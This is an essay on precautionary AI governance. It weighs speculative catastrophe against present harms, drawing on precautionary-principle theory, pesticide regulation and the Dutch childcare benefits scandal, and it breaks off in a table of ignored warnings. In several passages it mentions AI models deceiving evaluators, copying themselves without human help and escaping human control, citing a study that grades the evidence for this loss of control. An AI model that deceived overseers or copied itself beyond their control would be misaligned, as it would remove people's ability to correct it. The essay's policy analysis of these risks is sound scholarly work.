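# How precautionary AI governance should weigh speculative catastrophe against present vulnerability

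## What precaution means and what is in dispute

Precaution means acting against a threat before the evidence for it is complete. A regulator of artificial intelligence has limited staff and can hold politicians' attention for only a limited time, so it first has to decide where to assign its people. Some researchers want those resources used to prevent a catastrophe that has never happened and has no reliable probability, such as people losing control of a very capable AI system. Meanwhile, automated decisions have already wrongly denied people jobs, loans and welfare payments. An inspector who tests a new model for signs of deception has less time to check hiring systems for bias.

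In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) grade 19 empirical studies that bear on loss of control. They conclude that an authority short of resources should neither dismiss the risk nor take resources away from risks with better evidence. This advice rules out the extremes, but it helps less when the budget is fixed, because adding a post for one kind of risk then leaves one fewer for the others.

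Timing makes the choice harder. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review begun under a mandate from governments, describes an "evidence dilemma" about when to act. A government that acts early may lock in measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, but the 2026 edition narrowed the scope to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capability and left the wider concerns to others, including a United Nations scientific panel.

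Two answers to the regulator's problem recur in the debate. Worst-case precaution prioritises avoiding the most disastrous outcome that is realistically possible. Justice-centred precaution gives special weight to who is exposed to harm, who pays for protection and who takes part in the decision. A government can pursue both without contradiction, but they often compete for the same staff.

### The three parts of a precautionary principle

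A precautionary principle is a rule that permits or requires protective action against a serious possible harm before the harm has been scientifically established. There are many such rules, and most share a harm condition, an evidence condition and a remedy, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*. The economist Alan Randall gives the general form: if the evidence is stronger than E that an activity poses a threat more serious than T, apply a remedy more potent than R. Applying the rule requires setting E, T and R, and most of the dispute is about where to set them.

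The best-known text is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Its harm condition is "threats of serious or irreversible damage", which excludes harms that are both small and easily mended. Its evidence condition is a prohibition: "lack of full scientific certainty shall not be used as a reason for postponing" action. Its remedy is "cost-effective measures".

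This is a weak rule. It rules out only one excuse for delay, so a government that cites a different one, such as expense, has not broken it. States need not wait for full certainty before acting, but the rule sets no minimum level of evidence.

The philosopher of science Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, treats all three parts as adjustable and gives two sample versions. In the stricter one, the mere possibility of irreversible harm is enough to ban an activity. In the milder one, the regulator needs some scientific evidence of irreversible harm, and then need only substitute an alternative where feasible. The harm condition is the same in both, and only the evidence and the remedy differ. The harm condition can also be adjusted. Without the words "serious or irreversible", any nuisance would trigger Principle 15. Some drafters also add a rule about the burden of proof,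 which the Wingspread Statement of 1998 places on whoever proposes the activity.

This three-part structure favours neither distant catastrophe nor present harm. It fits both "if there is some evidence that a hiring system unfairly rejects disabled applicants, the employer must test it before using it" and "if a new model might escape human control, nobody may train it". The second rule is much stronger because it requires less evidence and imposes a harsher remedy.

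Applying the precautionary principle to AI needs its own argument. In *Prevention, Precaution, Logic and Law* (2009), the environmental lawyer Trouwborst found that general international law contained the principle only for the environment. An EU proposal to extend it explicitly to human health had failed at a world summit in 2002. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the principle applies to AI because alarm among leading experts meets the Rio threshold of serious or irreversible damage.

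### Prevention, precaution and deep uncertainty

Prevention deals with harm whose causes people already understand, and precaution with harm that they suspect. Trouwborst illustrates prevention with an example from the lawyer Nicolas de Sadeleer. In Russian roulette, the player knows that the chance of death is one in six, so objecting to the game doesn't require a precautionary principle. As knowledge of a danger grows, the same protective measure becomes less precautionary and more preventive.

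On this division, wrongful automated decisions seem to call for prevention and loss of control for precaution. A defender of worst-case precaution could go further and argue that people whom AI harms today have discrimination law and the courts, so the precautionary principle should be reserved for dangers that ordinary law cannot reach. This argument has some merit, but it assumes that present harms are better understood than they often are. Bengio and colleagues find that cases of AI-generated scams, blackmail and fake intimate images are well documented, but that systematic data on their frequency and severity are limited. A regulator may know that a system has wronged some people without knowing how many, or whom it will wrong next. Trouwborst himself thinks the line between prevention and precaution is hard to maintain in practice, since every measure against a risk is arguably precautionary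 to some degree.

Decision theorists draw a related distinction between risk and uncertainty. Under risk, a decision-maker can list the possible outcomes and give each a probability. The standard method is to choose the option with the highest expected value, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Under deep uncertainty, also called Knightian uncertainty, the decision-maker can list the outcomes but has no reliable probabilities with which to calculate expected value.

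If a safety measure costs 5 units and would certainly prevent a possible loss of 1,000, it is worth taking when the probability of that loss is above one in 200. But if serious estimates of the probability range from one in ten to one in 10,000, the expected benefit is between 100 units and 0.1 units, and comparing it with the cost doesn't settle whether to take the measure. Choosing a number in the middle only hides the uncertainty. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson uses the term "tuxedo fallacy" for treating uncertain probabilities as if they were known, after the casino gambler who does know the odds. Some decision rules don't need probabilities. One of them, maximin, picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Most real cases fall between known odds and complete ignorance because, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, people usually have a vague sense of what is more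 likely but no figure they could defend.

### Harm, vulnerability and justice

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Catastrophic risk is a wider term that covers any risk of very large-scale harm, whether or not humanity could recover. Present harm is harm that AI systems already cause, such as wrongful accusation, discrimination or exploitation.

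A person's or group's vulnerability is how badly a given hazard would hurt them because of poverty, age, dependence, discrimination or lack of redress. Suppose that a bank's fraud software wrongly freezes the accounts of two households. The hazard is the same for both, but one has savings elsewhere and a lawyer in the family, while the other misses its rent. Vulnerability would also matter in a catastrophe, which would hurt some people far more than others, although writers sometimes use "the vulnerable" to mean today's victims.

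Appeals to justice in this debate can refer to distributive, procedural or epistemic justice. Suppose a city buys software that assigns hours of home care. Distributive justice concerns who gets the benefits and who bears the harms. Every taxpayer gains a little from the software, while its errors harm disabled residents. Procedural justice concerns how the decision was made. The residents had no say in the purchase and have no way to appeal. Epistemic justice concerns whose knowledge counts. The residents report that the software misjudges their needs, but officials set the reports aside because the supplier's tests look good.

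All of these concerns have counterparts in the United Nations declaration. Principle 6 gives special priority to the least developed and most environmentally vulnerable countries, Principle 10 covers public participation and access to redress, and Principle 22 covers the knowledge of indigenous people. The wish to combine precaution with justice is therefore at least as old as the often-quoted statement of precaution in Principle 15, but the declaration puts these ideas in separate principles and gives no rule for trading one against another.

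Justice may favour future people over present victims. The political theorist Catriona McKinnon, as summarised in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, compares two bad outcomes of climate policy. In "Unnecessary Expenditure", governments pay for precautions that turn out to be pointless. In "Methane Nightmare", they skip the precautions and leave later generations a planet on which survival is very difficult. If justice requires making the worst-off as well off as possible, and the worst-off may be people not yet born, governments should pay for the precautions even if they cannot estimate the probability of catastrophe.

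Applied to AI, the argument still depends on the wasted money being a tolerable loss. The philosopher Simon Caney makes that condition explicit in a related argument from human rights, which holds that strict climate policy deprives nobody of their basic rights, at least if the affluent carry it out. If precaution against AI catastrophe took inspectors away from cases where automated decisions are harming people, a false alarm would hurt some of the worst-off, and McKinnon's comparison would be much closer.

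### The objection that precaution forbids everything

The standard objection, made by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, is that a strong precautionary principle leaves regulators with no permissible option. Such a principle requires them to act on any possible risk to health, safety or the environment, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. But restrictions carry possible risks too. A halt to AI development might delay a medicine or let a less careful developer take the lead, so the principle rules out the halt as well as the development.

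The trouble also arises in real policy. Trouwborst recalls that before the invasion of Iraq, President George W. Bush argued in classic precautionary terms, assuming the worst and refusing to wait for final proof of Iraqi weapons. But a war also threatens serious and irreversible harm. Steel uses the invasion to illustrate that the precautionary principle cannot justify an action unless some version of the principle can consistently recommend it.

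Defenders reply that the principle needs a limited scope. Most formulations cover only severe dangers, and Randall objects that Sunstein is criticizing a rule that any risk would trigger. He adds that the risks of acting and of not acting are rarely in balance. But a threshold alone is not enough to defend the principle because, as Steel points out, the side effects of a precaution may meet the same threshold of evidence. The principle then both recommends and forbids the same measure.

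Steel's answer is proportionality, which has two requirements. Consistency means that the version of the principle that justifies a precaution must not also condemn it. Efficiency means preferring the less costly of the precautions that pass. If a merely possible catastrophe is enough to justify halting AI development, then any catastrophe the halt might cause also counts, and the halt fails the consistency test. If the principle instead requires some scientific evidence of danger, the halt can pass, but only if the evidence of danger from AI meets that standard and the evidence of comparable danger from the halt does not.

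The ethicist Munthe (2020), in *Precautionary Principle*, gives the moral version, in which a defensible principle must balance the burdens of precaution against the burdens of a lack of it. These burdens may fall on different people, and the criteria of consistency and efficiency don't account for who bears them.

Sunstein also objects that weak principles are empty, because nobody really insists on absolute proof. The history of asbestos counts against this claim. For years regulators disregarded warnings because a link to lung disease had not been proven, and proof came too late for many of the people exposed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports that when Steel checked supposedly excessive precautions, often no regulation had followed, and where it had, it was mostly mild and easy to reverse, such as a warning label on products containing saccharin. These cases come from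 health and the environment, and restraints on AI might be more expensive.

### What "speculative" can mean

Sunstein's strong principle covers harms for which the evidence is "speculative", and the most common complaint against precaution about AI catastrophe is that the threat is speculative. The word has at least three meanings. It can mean that a threat is improbable, like a fire in a particular house this year, which insurers know is unlikely. It can mean that the probability is unknown, like the danger to people from a new chemical that harmed mice in one small study. Or it can mean that the threat is unprecedented, like the collapse of the first bridge built to a new design, even though an engineer may be able to calculate that the bridge will collapse.

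Whether a harm is improbable is a separate question from whether it is unprecedented. The collapse of the bridge is unprecedented but close to certain, while house fires are improbable but have happened countless times. The two kinds of harm also call for different responses. If a harm is improbable, the regulator can still multiply its probability by the size of the loss, and a large enough loss may justify protection. The regulator can't do this calculation if the probability is unknown. An unprecedented harm has no accident statistics, and Randall argues that ordinary risk management fails for singular events because it relies on the law of large numbers. The regulator then has to rely on evidence about mechanisms from experiments, models and analogies.

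People arguing about AI often confuse these meanings. Sceptics are right that AI has never caused an existential catastrophe, but this does not show that the danger is too unlikely to bother with, because human extinction would leave nobody to record a precedent. Advocates also go wrong when they conclude that the catastrophe must outrank everything else because no one can put a reliable probability on it.

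"Plausible" can mislead in the same way. The philosopher David Resnik, who wants precaution against plausible and serious threats, calls a threat plausible if scientific arguments support it, and he accepts that such a threat may be almost impossible. Uuk and colleagues use "plausible" and "speculative" as grades of evidence. They judge loss of control "weakly plausible" and state that the grade is not a probability. They grade one component, an AI system copying itself without human help, "speculative", because one of the two available studies supports it and the other counts against it. No study scored high on whether its results would hold outside the test setting. The lead author works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, though a campaigner would probably have wanted a higher grade. The studies cover systems only up to mid-2025, so the grades are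 weak evidence about the systems of late 2026.

### The four questions

Deciding whose harm triggers precaution requires deciding whether people not yet born count alongside people whom AI harms now, and whether the same injury weighs more when the person injured cannot recover from it.

Deciding what evidence is enough is partly a matter of deciding which error to guard against. Scientists normally guard against false alarms, but a regulator may have more reason to fear missing a real danger, depending on how much harm each error would do and to whom. Uuk and colleagues want regulators to adjust the evidence they expect to the kind of risk, since researchers cannot responsibly stage a real loss of control. But the evidence can be equally thin whether a danger is hard to test or does not exist.

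Precaution also raises disputes over who must prove safety and who should pay. Shifting the burden of proof to developers requires them to meet a set standard, not to prove absolute safety. It also changes their incentive to investigate risks. The legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri argues that under a rule of "safe until proven otherwise", a company may do better by not looking for them. Under Principle 16 of the United Nations declaration, the polluter should in principle bear the cost of pollution. AI precaution has no settled equivalent, so developers or taxpayers could pay, or people could lose a useful service.

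Finally, there is disagreement about who should decide. Sunstein worries that precaution gives too much room to ordinary people's biases about risk. Advocates of public participation answer that when the science is uncertain, the decision cannot be purely scientific, and that those who would bear the harm should have a part in it.

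## The Wingspread Statement and the tenfold safety factor for children

In January 1998, the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN) convened a meeting of 32 people at Wingspread, a conference centre in Racine, Wisconsin. Over a long weekend, they agreed on what a precautionary principle should require. SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) lists participants including university scientists, lawyers, a farmer, an official of Sweden's chemicals inspectorate, and people from Greenpeace, the United Steelworkers and the Indigenous Environmental Network. One participant, the attorney Gordon Durnil, had been campaign chairman for the Republican vice-president Dan Quayle. Nobody on the list gave a chemical manufacturer as an affiliation, although many of the duties the group proposed would have applied to manufacturers.

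Most of the harms that concerned the participants were already under way. Their statement lists high rates of learning deficiencies, asthma, cancer and birth defects, along with species extinctions, climate change, ozone depletion and worldwide contamination with toxic and nuclear materials. According to SEHN's *The Precautionary Principle, A Retrospective* (2018), the background included the contamination of Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State, and new research on synthetic chemicals that disrupt hormones. The participants often lacked proof of the cause. A family that blamed a particular chemical for a child's asthma had to prove the connection, usually after the damage was done. Precaution in this form covers both present harm whose cause is uncertain and future harm.

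The statement's central sentence calls for precautionary measures against threats to health or the environment "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically". This is stronger than Principle 15 of the Rio declaration because it creates a duty to act on any threat of harm, not only threats of serious or irreversible harm. The statement also places the burden of proof on the proponent of an activity and requires an "open, informed and democratic" process that includes the people who might be affected and examines the full range of alternatives, including no action.

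The statement sets no minimum level of evidence, but its organisers described one in a fact sheet two months later. *The Precautionary Principle* (Raffensperger, Tickner and colleagues, 1998) called for action when "substantial scientific evidence of any kind" gives good reason to suspect harm. The fact sheet uses smoking as an example, since many people quit when the evidence linking it to lung cancer was growing but not yet conclusive, and many who waited for proof died.

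The requirement to examine alternatives changes what a regulator has to find out. In the same newsletter, Joel Tickner contrasts it with conventional risk assessment, which looks for a safe level of exposure and, by one official estimate, needs at least 50 assumptions for an average chemical. A 1989 Massachusetts law instead requires firms that use large amounts of listed chemicals to study how they could use less, though they need not adopt any of the options. Between 1990 and 1995 their toxic emissions fell by more than two-thirds and their use of toxic chemicals by 20 per cent, and industry saved about $15 million. These figures come from a state institute that supports the programme, and they don't show how much of the fall was due to the law, because there is no comparison with other states.

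### What the statement leaves open

The philosophers Turner and Hartzell (2004) objected in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* that nobody could follow the Wingspread principle as written. It holds that precautionary measures "should be taken", but doesn't specify who should take them or who should bear the cost. The sentence on the burden of proof doesn't settle this, because proving safety and paying for protection are separate duties. A company might have to prove that its pesticide is safe while the public pays for the water filters. Turner and Hartzell consider assigning the duty to whoever carries out the activity or contributes to it, but with genetically modified food, that could include the researchers, the regulator who left the product unlabelled and the shopper who bought it.

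They also ask what counts as a threat. If the slightest indication of harm is enough, a gardener using a little weedkiller triggers the principle. If the principle requires some preliminary evidence of substantial harm, somebody has to decide how much, and a high enough requirement would exclude the uncertain cases the principle was written for. This difficulty is real but modest, because it means a regulator must choose a threshold and defend it, as courts do with standards of proof, but doesn't rule out a defensible one.

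Turner and Hartzell's last complaint is that the principle sets no upper limit on precaution. Another test or filter will nearly always reduce a risk a little more. Limiting the duty to cost-effective measures would help, but they reply that nobody can identify those measures without the causal knowledge and cost-benefit analysis that the principle was meant to avoid needing. That seems too strong. If two methods keep the same pesticide out of a school equally well, the school can choose the cheaper one without knowing how dangerous the pesticide is. But it can't tell from this comparison whether either method is worth the money.

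Turner and Hartzell suspect that the principle is plausible only because it is vague. They allow that it may work well as a banner for people who care about the environment and future generations, but it doesn't tell a decision-maker what to do in a particular case.

### Sharing the cost of precaution

In *Precaution and fairness*, Stabell and Steel (2018) have since given a fairly detailed answer to the question of cost. They start from the rule that whoever creates a risk should pay for the precautions against it. One reason is desert, since the person who endangers others has a greater responsibility than the people endangered. Another is that a company expecting to pay will look for a safer way to operate, or ask whether the activity is worth the risk at all.

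If there is good reason, the duty to share the cost then widens, first to those who benefit from the risky activity, then to those who benefit from the precaution, and finally to people with no stake in either. One reason is that the people who would otherwise pay may have a right to what they are doing, for example because they need it to survive. The other is that paying may harm them unjustly when others can better afford it.

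Stabell and Steel apply this to green sea turtles in Costa Rica. From 1982 the government allowed fishermen to catch 1,800 a year, but by the late 1990s poachers had pushed the number killed to many times that limit. In 1998 conservation groups and some ecotourism hotels invoked the precautionary principle in court. The fisheries authority answered that no scientific evidence proved the species faced extinction under its rules. In February 1999 the Constitutional Court struck down the regulation that permitted the hunt, and some fishermen lost their livelihoods.

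Desert, rights and ability to pay lead to different answers here. Suppose a fisherman earns $5,000 a year, $3,000 of it from turtles, and his family needs $4,000 to live. The ban leaves him with $2,000.

- By desert, he receives nothing, because his fishing endangered the turtles.
- By his right to subsistence, others owe him $2,000, which brings the family back to $4,000.
- By ability to pay, richer organisations that wanted the ban cover the whole $3,000.

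Stabell and Steel conclude that a ban without compensation would have been unjust, and that those who gained from the precaution should contribute. Their framework rules out paying the fisherman nothing, but it has no formula for choosing between $2,000 and $3,000. It also treats the turtle fishermen as one group. If poachers did most of the damage, a fisherman who kept to the quota deserved less of the burden than the argument from desert implies.

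A conservation organisation and the National Park Service compensated and retrained many of the fishermen. The village of Tortuguero, where the turtles nest, also gained from tourism. The fishermen of the port of Limón gained little from tourism and apparently received nothing. Stabell and Steel think there is a case for compensating them too, since they lost the same livelihood and differed only in where they lived.

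A claim of poverty should not always excuse a party from paying for precautions. Stabell and Steel contrast the turtle fishermen with a company, Nautilus Minerals, that proposed to mine the seabed off Papua New Guinea. Nautilus expected revenues of more than $1 billion, but the government would have received about $41 million in taxes, duties and royalties. The country is fairly poor, but the people at risk were its coastal villagers, who stood to gain little. Stabell and Steel therefore think the company and the government, as its prospective partner, should pay for precautions without passing the cost on to citizens.

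### Ten times more protection for children

Stabell and Steel deal with who pays, but a regulator also needs to know what counts as a threat and how much precaution is enough. For pesticides in food, the United States Congress had already set a number for how much. It passed the Food Quality Protection Act unanimously in both houses in 1996, with support from pesticide manufacturers, paediatricians and environmentalists, according to *Benefits and Risks of Pesticide Testing on Humans* (Needleman, Reigart and colleagues, 2005). The main impetus was a 1993 National Research Council report on pesticides in children's diets, according to *Two Decades of Enhancing Children's Environmental Health Protection*. Children's bodies are still developing, and their exposure differs from adults'.

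Regulators start from the highest dose that has no observed harmful effect on laboratory animals. Suppose this is 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. They divide it by 10 because people may be more sensitive than the animals, and by 10 again because some people are more sensitive than others, which gives a limit of 0.1 milligrams per kilogram a day. The Act adds another factor of 10 for infants and children, which lowers the limit to 0.01. For a 12-kilogram child, the permitted daily intake falls from 1.2 milligrams to 0.12.

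The factor accounts for both possible harm before or after birth and gaps in the data on children. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) may use a different margin only if "reliable data" show that it will be safe for infants and children. In the example, reducing the factor to 1 returns the limit to 0.1, while a factor of 3 gives a limit of about 0.033.

Under this rule, missing data count against the pesticide. The Wingspread participants later asked for a similar burden of proof, but the Act defines it much more precisely. The Act also gives manufacturers a reason to study effects on young animals, because good results may lead to a higher limit. The choice of 10 is partly a convention. Naidenko (2020), in *Application of the Food Quality Protection Act children's health safety factor*, traces the older hundredfold margin to 1954 and notes that people's sensitivity can vary by more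 than a factor of ten. Still, with a fixed number, a regulator knows how much precaution is enough, which the Wingspread principle does not specify.

In practice the agency has often set the presumption aside. *Pesticides and environmental injustice in the USA* (Donley, Bullard and colleagues, 2022) cites a review of 412 decisions, carried out by Congress's audit office. The agency had kept the tenfold factor in 22 per cent of them, reduced it in 75 per cent and raised it in 3 per cent. Naidenko examined 47 more recent assessments of pesticides other than organophosphates, a class of insecticides that can harm the nervous system. She found an extra factor in only 12 per cent of the cases that dealt with long-term exposure through food. Of the 12 organophosphates she examined, 11 had the full factor.

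A low rate doesn't by itself show that the agency broke the law, since the Act permits a reduction when the data are good. The dispute is about whether they are. Donley and colleagues object that the agency often relies on two or three rodent studies funded by the manufacturer. Naidenko reports that in 2017 the agency reversed its earlier tenfold factor for the insecticide chlorpyrifos, citing an unpublished study by the manufacturer that compared young and adult rats. She works for the Environmental Working Group and Donley for the Center for Biological Diversity, both of which campaign for stricter pesticide rules. But their criticism identifies a weakness in the Act, which is that its presumption in favour of children protects them only as well as the agency's standard for "reliable data" allows.

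The Act also protects some vulnerable people but not others. Its standard of "reasonable certainty that no harm will result" covers exposure through food and in the home but not at work. For farmworkers, the agency weighs a pesticide's harm against its benefits. Donley and colleagues report that 83 per cent of American farmworkers identify as Hispanic or Latinx and that a third have family incomes below the poverty line. On grounds of justice, they would extend the no-harm standard to people who work with pesticides and ultimately have the United States adopt the precautionary principle.

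### When precaution causes injustice

Other critics think that justice counts against precaution. Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar (2023), in *Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle*, report the charge that precaution has done serious and unjust harm. Banning a pesticide in a poor country, for example, may allow malaria to spread. Wealthy societies can then indulge their desire for safety while others are harmed. Some firms have also used precaution to get rid of smaller competitors that could not afford the required tests.

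Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar accept that putting safety ahead of gains is not always wise, but they ask what kind of principle precaution is. One view, which they take from the philosophers Petrenko and McArthur, is that precaution is a moral rule against exposing people to severe risks without their consent. On this view, nobody may play Russian roulette with another person's head, however much others would gain. But governments allow road traffic, which is certain to kill people who never agreed to the risk, partly because fast and cheap transport is convenient. If precaution were a moral rule, they argue, convenience could never outweigh it, and ordinary public policy would be immoral.

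They therefore treat precaution as a political principle for a community that wants to avoid imposing risks without consent but also has other goals, such as food, income and mobility. A country with a famine may reasonably accept farming methods that a rich country would reject. This argument depends on their claim that the reasons for permitting traffic are not moral ones. A defender of the moral view could answer that roads also carry ambulances and food, so the duty not to endanger people conflicts with other duties.

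To make the principle usable, they propose five conditions. The practice must bring a real benefit, it must be scientifically plausible that the practice causes harm, and the harm must be significant. There must also be no morally acceptable situation in which the potential victims would give informed consent, and the benefit must be too small to compensate for the harm. If all five hold, the community should switch to an alternative that doesn't impose such a risk. If no alternative exists, it should reduce the harm, and if that is impossible too, it should ban the practice until new evidence justifies reconsidering it.

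The scheme handles the malaria example fairly well. People who live with malaria might accept a pesticide's risks in return for protection from mosquitoes, and then the conditions for a ban wouldn't hold. All five conditions might hold in a town without malaria that sprays the same chemical on its lawns.

The scheme does less well when the benefits and the harm fall on different people. Suppose a factory enriches a city of a million and may poison a village of 200. No villager would consent. But if the city's gain is large enough to compensate for the harm overall, the fifth condition fails and the scheme doesn't call for precaution. A community that refuses to trade away a minority's health could count that harm as one that no gain compensates, but then the villagers' protection depends on the majority's values. Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar recommend public debate to set those values.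 They leave who pays out of the principle because they want it to hold under any economic system. Their scheme might therefore support Costa Rica's ban on turtle fishing, but it could not settle whether the fishermen of Limón should be compensated.

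## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From April 2013 to November 2019, the Dutch tax authority ran a computer model every month to choose which benefit claims its staff should check by hand. Over roughly the same years, the authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and drove many of them into debt by demanding the money back. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The harm is well documented, so the case is a good test of whether precaution can help people whom AI already harms, or whether they only need the law enforced.

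*Xenophobic Machines* (2021), Amnesty International's investigation of the model, treats the model as a small but important part of a scandal that also involved harsh rules, rigid officials and a lack of redress. People often blame the model for the whole scandal.

### How the model chose claims

The Dutch state pays part of the childcare costs of parents who work or study. It covers up to 96 per cent for families with low incomes and 33.3 per cent for those with high incomes. It pays in advance and works out the final entitlement later, so there are always some parents who have to pay money back.

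The developers built the model using past examples of correct and incorrect claims. The more a new claim resembled the incorrect ones, the higher its risk score, which added up points from several dozen indicators. According to Amnesty, the authority approved low-scoring claims automatically and sent the highest-scoring ones to a civil servant, who was not told why the score was high. The model was meant to find errors, which could be innocent.

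One indicator in the model was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The data protection regulator found in 2020 that the model had used this indicator from at least March 2016 to October 2018, according to the Tweede Kamer's parliamentary inquiry report, *Ongekend onrecht* (2020). The government told Amnesty that considering citizenship did not make nationality a risk factor. This defence is weak because a model that treats all foreigners alike still treats them differently from Dutch citizens.

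Amnesty also concludes that racial prejudice motivated the authority. The evidence comes mostly from what staff did manually. After a fraud alert involving 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals, staff investigated all 6,047 applicants of that nationality, and some officials called families with Caribbean roots an "Antillean nest". But the citizenship indicator was discriminatory regardless of what its designers thought of foreigners.

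A second, less obvious indicator was called "age-BSN", after the number that identifies each resident in Dutch government records. An analysis in April 2022 found that it too had a discriminatory effect, and that the people selected were often single, on low incomes and without Dutch nationality. Dienst Toeslagen, the benefits office, reports this finding in *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), a study of what happened to people after the model selected them.

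### What officials did with the selected claims

The model selected almost 93,000 claims for officials to check, of which about 26,000 were for childcare benefit and the rest for rent benefit. Officials, not the model, decided whether claimants were entitled to money, and they reduced or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70 per cent of cases. Amnesty reports that selection suspended payments immediately, but the benefits office says it delayed payment on new claims, while existing claims continued at the old rate until the check was finished.

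To find out whether officials treated these people more harshly than others, Dienst Toeslagen compared 1,200 files that the model had selected with 1,200 from other kinds of check. For childcare, the comparison group was people whom officials had checked because their benefit was high. Excluding files that the researchers chose because the applicant was a recognised victim of the scandal, 146 of 500 model-selected childcare applicants were recognised victims, compared with 145 of 500 in the comparison group. How a check started seems to have made little difference to what happened next.

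This doesn't show that the checks were fair. The office studied its own procedures and did not judge whether any decision was lawful. Its comparison group for rent benefit also proved unsuitable. People with high childcare benefits tend to have low incomes, so officials may have treated both groups equally badly.

A rough count also suggests that the model was only part of the problem. Of the more than 80,000 people it selected, about 5,500 had been recognised as victims by January 2024. But at least 19,000 parents had already received compensation by mid-2021, so the model cannot have selected most of them.

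Much of the damage came from what the parliamentary inquiry calls the "all-or-nothing" approach. If a parent had not paid their full share of the childcare costs, or a signature was missing, the authority reclaimed the benefit for the entire year. The authority chose this approach although no statute clearly required it, and the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld it until October 2019.

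The authority also stopped benefits for whole groups of parents when it suspected their childcare agency of fraud. Senior officials discussed this as an "80% wrong, 20% right" approach, but they had no figures to support the ratio. The benefits office was also under financial pressure. In 2013 it received €25 million for extra checks, on condition that it recoup the same amount every year by reducing wrongful payments.

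### Why poorer families lost more

Suppose two families each spend €8,000 a year on childcare, and each fails to pay a small part of its own share. The poorer family receives a benefit of 96 per cent of the cost, or €7,680, and the richer one 33.3 per cent, or €2,664. Under the all-or-nothing approach, each has to repay its whole benefit, so the poorer family owes almost three times as much for the same mistake.

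According to Amnesty, the authority also added a finding of "deliberate intent or gross negligence" by default, without checking, if it regarded parents as fraudsters and they owed more than €3,000. It did the same to those who had received more than €10,000 in a year. In the example, only the poorer family crosses either threshold.

Parents without the label could ask for a repayment plan that matched their means, and after two years the authority stopped actively collecting whatever was left. Parents with the label had to repay the whole debt in 24 equal monthly instalments. For the poorer family, each instalment was €320, as much as its share of the childcare costs for a whole year. If the family could not pay, the authority could seize its car or force the sale of its home, and the family might be refused debt counselling. According to estimates in 2019 memos to the state secretary, the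 authority had turned down about two-thirds of requests for a personal plan because of the label.

Parents also had to prove their innocence, often without knowing what they had done wrong. Amnesty reports that the authority consistently refused to say which evidence was missing. In the benefits office's sample, 221 of the model-selected childcare applicants did not fully answer a request for information, and only 71 of them got a reminder. The comparison group received even fewer, with 14 reminders for 197 people.

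Few people challenged the decisions. The 93,000 claims led to 3,700 formal objections and 334 appeals. Yet in the childcare sample, 46 of the 67 people who objected or asked for a revision succeeded. Many who did neither might also have succeeded, although people with strong cases are probably more likely to object. Legal advice was of limited help while the highest court accepted demands for full repayment, and lawyers could not challenge a model whose existence was secret. EU data protection law gives people a right to learn the logic of a decision only if it is fully automated. Amnesty points out that the parents who most needed this right therefore lost it, because their claims went to a civil servant.

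### Fines and compensation

In December 2021 the data protection regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million for how it handled data on applicants' nationality. The total combined three fines, two of which the regulator had increased because the processing was discriminatory, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021). In April 2022 the regulator fined the authority another €3.7 million over a separate register of fraud suspicions, according to Holla's *Tijdlijn 5 jaar AVG* (2023), a law firm's list of privacy fines. Taxpayers paid both fines, and neither compensated the parents.

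The amounts parents had to repay varied, but Amnesty reports that they easily reached tens of thousands of euros. In December 2020 the government promised at least €30,000 to every parent wrongly accused of fraud. By mid-2021, 42,000 people had come forward and 19,000 had been paid, for a total of at least €570 million, almost 23 times the annual savings target of €25 million. The comparison covers the whole scandal and not just the model, but it suggests how much a target based only on money saved can leave out.

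Amnesty objected that the fixed sum offered no effective redress for discrimination. By December 2024 the government had not decided whether to compensate people for the model's use. Some harms are also hard to repair with money. *Erfenis van onrecht* (2025), a report by the Commissie Toeslagen en Uithuisplaatsingen on children from affected families who were taken into care, lists damaged relationships between children and parents among the lasting effects.

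The tax authority remained under intensified supervision in 2026. In March the regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, sent the finance ministry *Herbeoordeling privacyorganisatie van de Belastingdienst* (2026), a new assessment of how the tax authority organises its privacy work. In May a commission called for a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because it risked discrimination, NL Times reported.

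### Precaution or enforcement

On one view, the Dutch parents did not need a precautionary principle. Anyone could foresee that scoring people by citizenship would disadvantage foreigners, and data protection law already forbade it. The trade publication Computable reports that the tax authority should also have erased its records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities by January 2014. It still held them for 1.4 million people in 2018, according to the tax publisher Nextens. Parents raised concerns with the data protection regulator in 2017, but it did not open an investigation until 2019. It then missed its own deadline of autumn 2020 for deciding on a sanction because it was short of staff, so a larger staff might have helped these families more than a new principle.

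The other view is that nobody can be sure which groups a model will harm before it is in use, so the agency should first have to show that it is safe. The "age-BSN" indicator supports this view. Its name does little to suggest discrimination, and the analysis that revealed its effect came almost two years after the authority abandoned the model. Comparing the people the model selected with all applicants could have revealed the problem much earlier. Amnesty found that the authority had not assessed the risks to human rights before it began.

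The two views can be tested against the warnings that officials received, which the Tweede Kamer inquiry and Amnesty document.

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | The Council of State advises adding a hardship clause to the benefits law | The cabinet refuses because exceptions would slow down payments |
| 2009 | The state's lawyer recommends judging each case individually and sees room for partial repayment | The benefits office chooses full repayment |
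| August 2013 | Officials tell the social affairs minister that full repayment is a very severe penalty for parents who did not know the rules | The policy continues |
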